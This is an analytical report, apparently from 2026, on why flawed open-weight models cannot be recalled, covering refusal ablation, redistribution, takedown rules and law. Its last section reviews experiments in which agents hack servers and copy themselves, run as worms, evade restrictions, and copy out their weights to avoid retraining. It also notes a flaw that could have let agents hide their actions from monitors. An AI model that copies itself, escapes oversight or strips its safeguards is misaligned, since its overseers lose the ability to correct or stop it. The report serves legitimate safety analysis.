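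The outside evidence on these repairs is less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

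Both pauses affected models in training or internal use, so OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in 2025 is still the better example of recalling a product from customers. But the pauses show that a company in control of the computers can stop a model before fully understanding the fault, try a repair, and stop the model again if the repair is inadequate. OpenAI planned similar monitors for customers' use of Astra, which would halt a suspicious task or ask the user to review it. It expected them to interrupt some legitimate work too.

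Central control can also spread a fault. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users reached them the same way the fix did, and just as quickly.

### Getting a fix to published copies

During the September pause, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a free data compression tool built into much web software. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but that nobody had released a new version, so most users went months without the fix. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so anyone responsible for a website can check whether they need to update.

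Open-weight models have the same problem, and no equally well-established system for tracing a flaw from a source model to its derivatives.

| Step | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | The operator's monitoring and users' complaints | Reports from users or researchers |
| Limit the harm | Suspend the model or one of its features | Warn people and ask websites to remove copies |
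| Make the fix | Retrain the model or restore an earlier version | Retrain the source model, then update each derivative |
| Deliver it | Replace the model on the operator's computers | Wait for people to download it |
| Check the result | Test the version now in service | Test the new version, without knowing who still runs the old one |

Updating a derivative need not mean starting again. When the company in the story of Tern corrects its advice about drug doses, it could publish the difference between the corrected weights and the faulty ones. The first hobbyist could then add that difference to the refusal-ablated copy:

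updated copy = ablated copy + (corrected source − faulty source).

This is the same kind of arithmetic people use to merge models, so it requires weights with a matching layout, and it may not transfer the whole correction. The hobbyist would have to test the result and the redistributor compress it again, but no one in the chain would have to repeat all their earlier work.

The bigger obstacle is that users want some corrections and not others. The student with the wrong drug doses has good reason to update, but someone who chose a model because it never refuses has no reason to install one that does. If the company's correction also strengthened Tern's refusals, the hobbyist might leave it out for that reason alone. Missing refusals are therefore much harder to correct than false medical advice, even if the fixes are equally easy to make.

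### The redistributor that disappeared

Websites can at least remove copies, and there is one large-scale case. The second-largest redistributor in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* had published 936 compressed copies of safeguard-removed models, about 11 percent of those in the survey. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face.

10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account's models or why. Hugging Face may have banned the account, or the owner may have deleted it. About a quarter of the models were ordinary ones, so whoever removed them did not target only the models without safeguards. The largest redistributor had three times as many copies of models without safeguards, and 10a Labs doesn't report any action against it. If Hugging Face were removing accounts for redistributing these models, it would probably have removed that one too.

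10a Labs uses the case to argue that copies outlast removal. It says the 936 models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but does not report looking for those copies. It had the models' names, so it could have searched for other copies of each one and reported how many it found.

By a rough estimate, most of the models probably survived. The average original has about 2.4 compressed copies. If redistributors chose models at random, the models this account had copied would have an average of about 2.1 copies each from other accounts, and around 12 percent would have none, so about 110 of the 936 would have lost their only compressed copy. The true number could be higher, because popular models attract far more copies than others, or lower, because the big redistributors tend to choose the same models. Even for those 110, the uncompressed original was probably still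 online, and anyone with suitable software could compress it again.

Image-generating models provide better evidence of survival. When the website Civitai deleted models that imitated real people, users organised an archive of copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they made the copies hard to find in a Hugging Face search for a celebrity's name. They also built a separate website where a user could enter a deleted model's old address, or a code calculated from its file, and get a link to the new copy.

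People who modify language models are also preparing for takedowns. Weidmann told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that he is working to keep his tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove the models made with it.

### Places where spread can be slowed

Safeguard-removed models have no point of correction, in the sense of someone who can repair, restrict or withdraw a model everywhere it runs. Some correction may still be possible, because many people obtain and run these models through a small number of services.

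*Uncensored Open-weight Models* calls redistribution, which three accounts dominate, the narrowest point in the supply. Acting against those accounts would have more effect than acting against a similar number of the people who remove safeguards. But the effect might not last, because users who now request copies from the largest account could ask someone else or learn to do the conversion themselves.

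Ollama's catalogue may matter more for applications, because it makes models easy to install. If Ollama dropped a model, a programmer could still find the file elsewhere and install it by hand, but even that small effort might deter some people.

Companies that run modified models for customers have the most control. Venice.ai or Abliteration could withdraw a model from all its customers in a day, just as OpenAI could. These services may become more important as models grow. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the largest open models now take up about a terabyte, far too much for an ordinary laptop. Someone who wants a refusal-ablated model of that size has to buy expensive hardware, rent it or use a hosted service. A company that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running, but it can close an account after a complaint.

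None of these measures affects files that people already have, but slowing the spread still helps because people keep replacing old models with new ones. If each new safeguard-removed model took months to become easy to find and run, casual users would spend those months with something weaker. Determined users would hardly be affected, and they are the ones who matter in the weakest-link scenario, so these measures do more to reduce common abuse than to prevent a single catastrophe.

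### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's policy on uploads bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, according to the copy in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, an independent archive of websites' terms. The policy allows the company to remove content, disable access to it or close accounts. It also tells uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas labels that clause as applying to Australian users.

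Hugging Face's policy restricts content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The site hosts thousands of models openly labelled as having their safeguards removed, which indicates that the company does not apply the clause to every model that will write malware on request. Plenty of ordinary coding models can write malware too. Hugging Face seems to judge models by their apparent purpose or their illegality, and not to treat the removal of refusals as a violation in itself.

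Enforcement depends partly on users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion on the model's page. This lets the maker respond, but it may deter people from reporting a model whose fans will read the complaint. The company's general approach, according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), is to encourage users and makers to settle conflicts between themselves and to intervene only when necessary.

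Hugging Face sometimes restricts models it hosts. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. In 2023 the company announced that consent was a core value, including consent to how people's identities are represented. But 404 Media later found thousands of image models of real people on the site, so a written rule is weak evidence of what the company removes.

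Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that the site will continue to carry open-weight models from every developer. By 21 October, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the site's content policy, which was still dated April 2025. Seven weeks is too short to judge the new owner, and a company can change how strictly it enforces a policy without changing the text.

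### Safeguards built in before release

Since a developer can't recall published weights, some researchers have tried to make models that remain safer after other people change them. The simplest idea is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to give answers it could otherwise produce. Ablation exposes those answers again, but it can't expose information the model never learned.

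In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents using a list of terms, then used a trained classifier to select which to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

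The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training. Those safeguards have usually failed within a few dozen steps. Undoing the filtering therefore requires a large collection of specialised text and the computing power to train on it, which is much harder than running a free tool for a few minutes.

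But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Filtering therefore gives more protection in an offline chatbot than in an agent with tools.

Filtering the training text also works better against some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge of pathogens occupies a fairly small part of the text, so a developer can remove it and keep most of the biology. Writing a fraudulent email takes only ordinary language skills, and much of what helps an attacker break into a computer also helps an engineer secure it. Filtering out all of that would make the model much less useful. Filtering would not prevent the changes in optimism or honesty that some modified models showed, since those have little to do with any particular body of knowledge.

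Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried a broader approach in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web pages for safety, rewrote harmful ones to explain the harm, and added examples of refusals and moral reasoning to the main body of training text. On standard tests, about 8 percent of attacks succeeded against the resulting small models, compared with about 39 percent against the comparison models. The new models performed just as well on general tasks.

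A model that resists attacks through prompts may still be vulnerable to changes in its weights. Refusals learned early in training may be as easy to erase as those learned late. The ablated OLMo-3 kept its moral judgment but still complied with harmful requests, so early training may give a model lasting moral judgment without making it act on that judgment.

Researchers have defeated several safeguards that seemed durable when they were first published. Developers have to apply all such safeguards before release, so these methods can't change the already released Llama and Qwen models that most of today's safeguard-removed copies come from.

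### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation, unless their models are among the most powerful, those with "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

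Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but only for a large modification. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Training Tern's 14 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 calculations, so the one-third threshold would be 2.8 × 10^23. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Tern on 10 million tokens uses about 8.4 × 10^17, less than 1/300,000 of that threshold. Refusal ablation takes even less, and compression involves no training.

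The test therefore exempts almost everyone who removes safeguards from models or redistributes the results. It sensibly spares small firms from writing reports about minor changes, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's refusals takes so few resources. Modifiers may still have duties under other rules, for instance if they sell a system for a use that the Act treats as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire.

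The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a hosted model can comply by switching it off. The publisher of an open-weight model could take down its own page and ask others to do the same, but neither step would delete copies that people have already downloaded.

Some licences in effect give the developer a right to recall a model. Meta's Llama licence incorporates a policy that prohibits harmful uses, and lets Meta terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks it. That person must then delete the model, but Meta would have to find them first and perhaps go to court. Many Qwen models, however, come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them for any purpose. Alibaba therefore has no contractual ground to object when someone removes the refusals from one of these models.

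A developer with a restrictive licence could also try a copyright complaint. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices, and if the uploader properly disputes one, the complainant has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, so an uploader who contests the complaint might win.

American lawmakers have shown interest but have not passed a comparable federal law. In late April, members of the House of Representatives watched the counterterrorism consortium in Nebraska demonstrate refusal-ablated models. WXXI News reports that Representative Andy Ogles, who attended, was frightened by how readily available the material was. The AI Kill Switch Act, described on a page from Rep. Lieu's office, is among the proposals that followed the summer's security incidents.

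In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. The governor vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people run from published weights. Any similar rule has to make the same exception or, in effect, forbid developers to publish the models it covers.

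### The case for restriction

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI while they still have it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model is public, a government would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips, and Barnett rates such a release as almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might still be able to stop them from spreading further, although they could never be sure they had succeeded.

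Barnett adds that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A developer might discover what a model can do only after publishing it, or a hobbyist might discover it by modifying the model. He concludes that governments should act before clear signs of danger appear.

One could reply that the argument does not apply to current models. Barnett himself would let people keep running existing systems because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But he also counts a system as dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, so a developer could not meet his standard just by showing that a model refuses harmful requests.

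A more serious reply is that keeping the weights private doesn't solve the problem he describes. He acknowledges that nobody can prove a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and that a thief could steal a copy, so his plan is mainly to stop companies from training such models at all. Banning only the publication of weights would leave the most dangerous models with a few companies, whose own controls failed more than once in 2026.

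A narrower case for delay doesn't depend on Barnett's plan. The most capable open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by WXXI News. While a new hacking ability exists only in hosted models, companies can use those models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Publishing the weights immediately would give attackers the same ability before companies had time to make those repairs. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly people install the repairs, and Brotli's users waited months for theirs.

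### The case for openness

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and other organisations signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open weights. They argued that open models widen access to AI and keep businesses from depending on a single supplier, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. They accepted that developers have less control once the weights are public, but preferred targeted safeguards to general limits.

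Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models. Companies with closed models would likewise profit from restrictions. It is harder to tell which targeted safeguards the letter's supporters have in mind. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data is a good candidate, since it costs little and withstands a fair amount of tampering. Rules for users are easy to write, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see who is breaking them.

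According to WXXI News, Weidmann fears that keeping unrestricted models from the public would make the current power structure permanent. This is a reasonable objection to letting a few companies decide what everyone may ask. It is less convincing for weapons, because being able to make one, such as a new pathogen, doesn't enable people to defend themselves against it.

Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, argues that openness makes technology safer because more people can examine it. He draws on the intrusion at Hugging Face, where an open model did the analysis that closed models had refused to do. He compares a model to a hammer, whose maker can do only so much to make it safe, and he would put more effort into responsible use.

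The intrusion supports publishing weights but gives little reason to remove safeguards. The comparison with a hammer also assumes that a person is using the tool, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working without human direction. OpenAI could pause them because it ran them. If a stranger had run similar agents from downloaded weights on rented machines, investigators would have had to find the machines and persuade their owners to shut them down. The stranger could then have started again elsewhere with the same weights.

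## Tests of open-weight agents that copy themselves

Attacking agents on rented machines stop when the person running them stops paying. In the replication scenario, agents find their own machines and no longer depend on that person. Several research groups tested parts of this scenario in 2026. The open-weight models in their tests were ordinary releases, not copies with safeguards removed. Some of these models completed every step, but only where people had made the work easier.

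### Told to copy, or told to keep running

An agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it run commands and see the results. To copy itself, an agent has to get control of another machine, copy the model and harness there, and start them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to do this from the inclination to do it, and their experiment for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, measured only ability. They told each agent to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of itself there.

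Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and used a language model to plan its attacks. They designed the worm to spread, so this study also didn't test whether the agent was inclined to copy itself. The agent's instructions said nothing about modifying itself, but on a few occasions it rewrote its own program to get around a restriction.

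Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came closer to testing inclination because their instructions never mentioned copying. They told 21 model versions, each running as a service on a cluster of computers, to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the full solution was to launch a separate service that the process would not shut down. All the published success rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests about ten runs per model.

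Twelve of the 15 open-weight versions launched extra instances in at least some runs, but only two found the full solution. DeepSeek-V3 found it in 50 percent of runs, and Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, found it in 10 percent. The best closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found it in 70 percent, though all of these models are now old.

Liu and colleagues describe the full solution as an escape from a threat to the agent's existence. But a human administrator with the same instructions would also start new instances when the old ones vanished. The agents didn't have to break into anything; the cluster's software started each new instance from a stored file. The extra instances are more worrying, because an agent that keeps starting them could use up a shared cluster's resources even if it has no wish to survive. DeepSeek-V3 went beyond three instances in 80 percent of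 runs, and a small Mistral model, which never solved the problem, did so in 70 percent.

There is little evidence that models try to copy themselves without such pressure. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. A fine-tune could therefore be far more inclined to copy itself than its source model. Han and Takahashi's audit of community fine-tunes did not test for this.

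### How often the copying worked

Air and colleagues tested four open-weight Qwen models on an isolated network. The model names include the number of parameters in billions. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia data-centre chips.

| Model | Hardware | Runs | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
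| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

In the 47 runs that it didn't refuse, the largest model gained full control of the server 30 times but set up a working copy only nine times.

The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from a successful copy of the largest model, they ran a second round against a new server, and 10 of 114 runs succeeded. In a third round, 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal succeeded. The researchers' software usually restarted the agent between rounds. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. The researchers had rented all four machines and set them up so that each could reach the next under the same name. This single demonstration shows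 that the process can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one A100 GPU. *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they withheld the model's name to avoid helping criminals. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network, and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent. They also report that it took over 73.8 percent of the network, but that is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the worm had identified.

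In these runs the worm copied its harness but not the language model. The model ran on a shared pool of 30 chips outside the network, and each copy sent its requests back through its parent to the first machine. Guan and colleagues tested moving the model separately, starting with full control of the target, and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They say the worm has no single point of failure by design, but the main runs could not confirm this, because switching off the first machine would presumably have cut every copy off from the model.

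### Easy targets and prepared tools

Both groups made their targets easy to break into. Each server in Air and colleagues' experiment had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details for the whole machine stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real websites rarely store login details that way. The agents also had the target's address, so they didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine. In the worm experiment, every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

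After the model kept making errors in the routine work of copying itself, Guan and colleagues also wrote tools that handled most of that work. With the tools, the model successfully copied itself on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

In October 2026, Anthropic published tests on even simpler targets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were open to anyone. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, was too large to copy itself onto these machines, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one it reached. It spread to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

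A better harness can make an existing model more capable. Guan and colleagues think earlier evaluations underestimated small models for this reason. Their harness also let the model read security notices published after its training had ended. Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public only in April and May 2026, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. An old model that nobody can withdraw may therefore become more dangerous as people publish better software for running it.

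### Finding and keeping a computer

A copied agent needs access to a chip that can run its model. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, most with enough memory for their model. But Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such a server that is also vulnerable. The worm's design reduces this problem, because one machine with a good chip can do the reasoning for copies on several weaker machines.

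An agent that rents computing power doesn't need to break in to a machine, but it needs an income to pay the rent. An A100 chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month. If the agent steals the computing power instead, the owner may notice a busy chip or a very large file transfer. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, for example, take up about 119 gigabytes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models were good at obtaining computing power in tests but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

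Household devices are easier to break into but very slow. Anthropic ran a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters on 15 linked Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out one attack would need about three days. A network of two million hijacked devices would have the computing power of only about 40 specialised AI chips, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

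### Why fragile copies can persist

Most attempts in these experiments failed, but a population of copies can grow even if its members usually fail. Suppose each attempt has a 6 percent chance of success, as in Air and colleagues' third round. If each copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it, it leaves an average of

0.06 × n

new copies. With 16 attempts the average is just below one, and the population tends to die out. With 17 it is just above one, and the population tends to grow.

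In Air and colleagues' tests, a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long, 17 attempts would take 9 to 17 hours. The paper cites a 2024 report that found companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, so a copy could have plenty of time. It would still need 17 suitable targets, which the researchers supplied in the laboratory.

Numbers also protect a population from being wiped out. Suppose there are 20 copies, and each has a 90 percent chance that its machine's owner finds and deletes it within a week. If the owners act independently, the chance that they delete all 20 is

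0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, or about 12 percent.

A single surviving copy could start the process again. But if one security update would remove every copy, and has a 90 percent chance of working, having 20 copies gives no more protection than having one.

The worm's copies apparently failed on some of the same machines. Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, five on the same machine would have had a 94 percent chance of at least one success, yet about ten of the 33 machines were never taken over during the week. Some of those machines may have faced few attempts, but it is more likely that no copy could take over certain machines, because all the copies used the same model and had the same limitations.

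Copies might become more varied if they changed as they spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can in principle evolve by copying their weights with random changes. But selection reduced the rate of change, and a model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Copies can also improve without changing their weights. In one of Anthropic's simulations, each copy of Qwen3.5-9B left its successors notes on what had worked. The success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to 84 percent in later ones, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*.

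Even without a central off switch, other people can limit the spread. According to the same article, internet providers can isolate infected networks, and a clean-up of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, removed 92 percent of it in 14 days. A clean-up that effective would greatly reduce the harm, although the remaining 8 percent could spread again if the devices were still vulnerable.

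### The modified models people actually have

The smallest model to complete the full process of copying itself in any of these tests had 27 billion parameters. No model of 3 to 8 billion parameters did, and models of that size make up 41 percent of the entries in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. In Anthropic's tests, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model could set up a language model on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware, but it couldn't complete the full process alone.

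Larger modified models are also available. The refusal-ablated Qwen3.5-27B that lost points on TruthfulQA is closely related to the most successful open model in Air and colleagues' tests. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a chatbot, but anyone with a suitable harness and a rented A100 could try to get it, or the ordinary version, to copy itself.

Removing refusals would probably increase self-copying less than one might expect. Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 7 percent of its first-round runs, counting refusals as failures. An ablated version that never refused, and succeeded as often as the original did when it didn't refuse, would have a rate of 19 percent. On the same assumption, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B would rise from 27 to 33 percent. A determined person could also keep trying with the ordinary model, because its refusals were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 percent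 of the time in the first round, never in the second and 78 percent of the time in the third.

Capability matters more, and open models are catching up quickly. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33 percent, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model released only two months before Air and colleagues published their results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 16 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 81 percent. The comparison is rough because the closed models used a different harness and copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. Open models generally trail closed ones by less than a year. If that holds for this task, they should match Opus 4.6 by early 2027.

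Anthropic forecasts that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The forecast extends a past trend to a task that small models can't yet complete. Anthropic also sells closed models and could benefit from fear of open ones. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that widespread autonomous replication is not imminent.

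A limited news search found no cases of a safeguard-removed model spreading by itself, only laboratory tests and warnings. A large outbreak would be hard to miss. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that such a model would have to send files of several gigabytes to each device it infected, and could hide better only by spreading more slowly. But investigators might miss a few copies on neglected servers or mistake them for ordinary malware.
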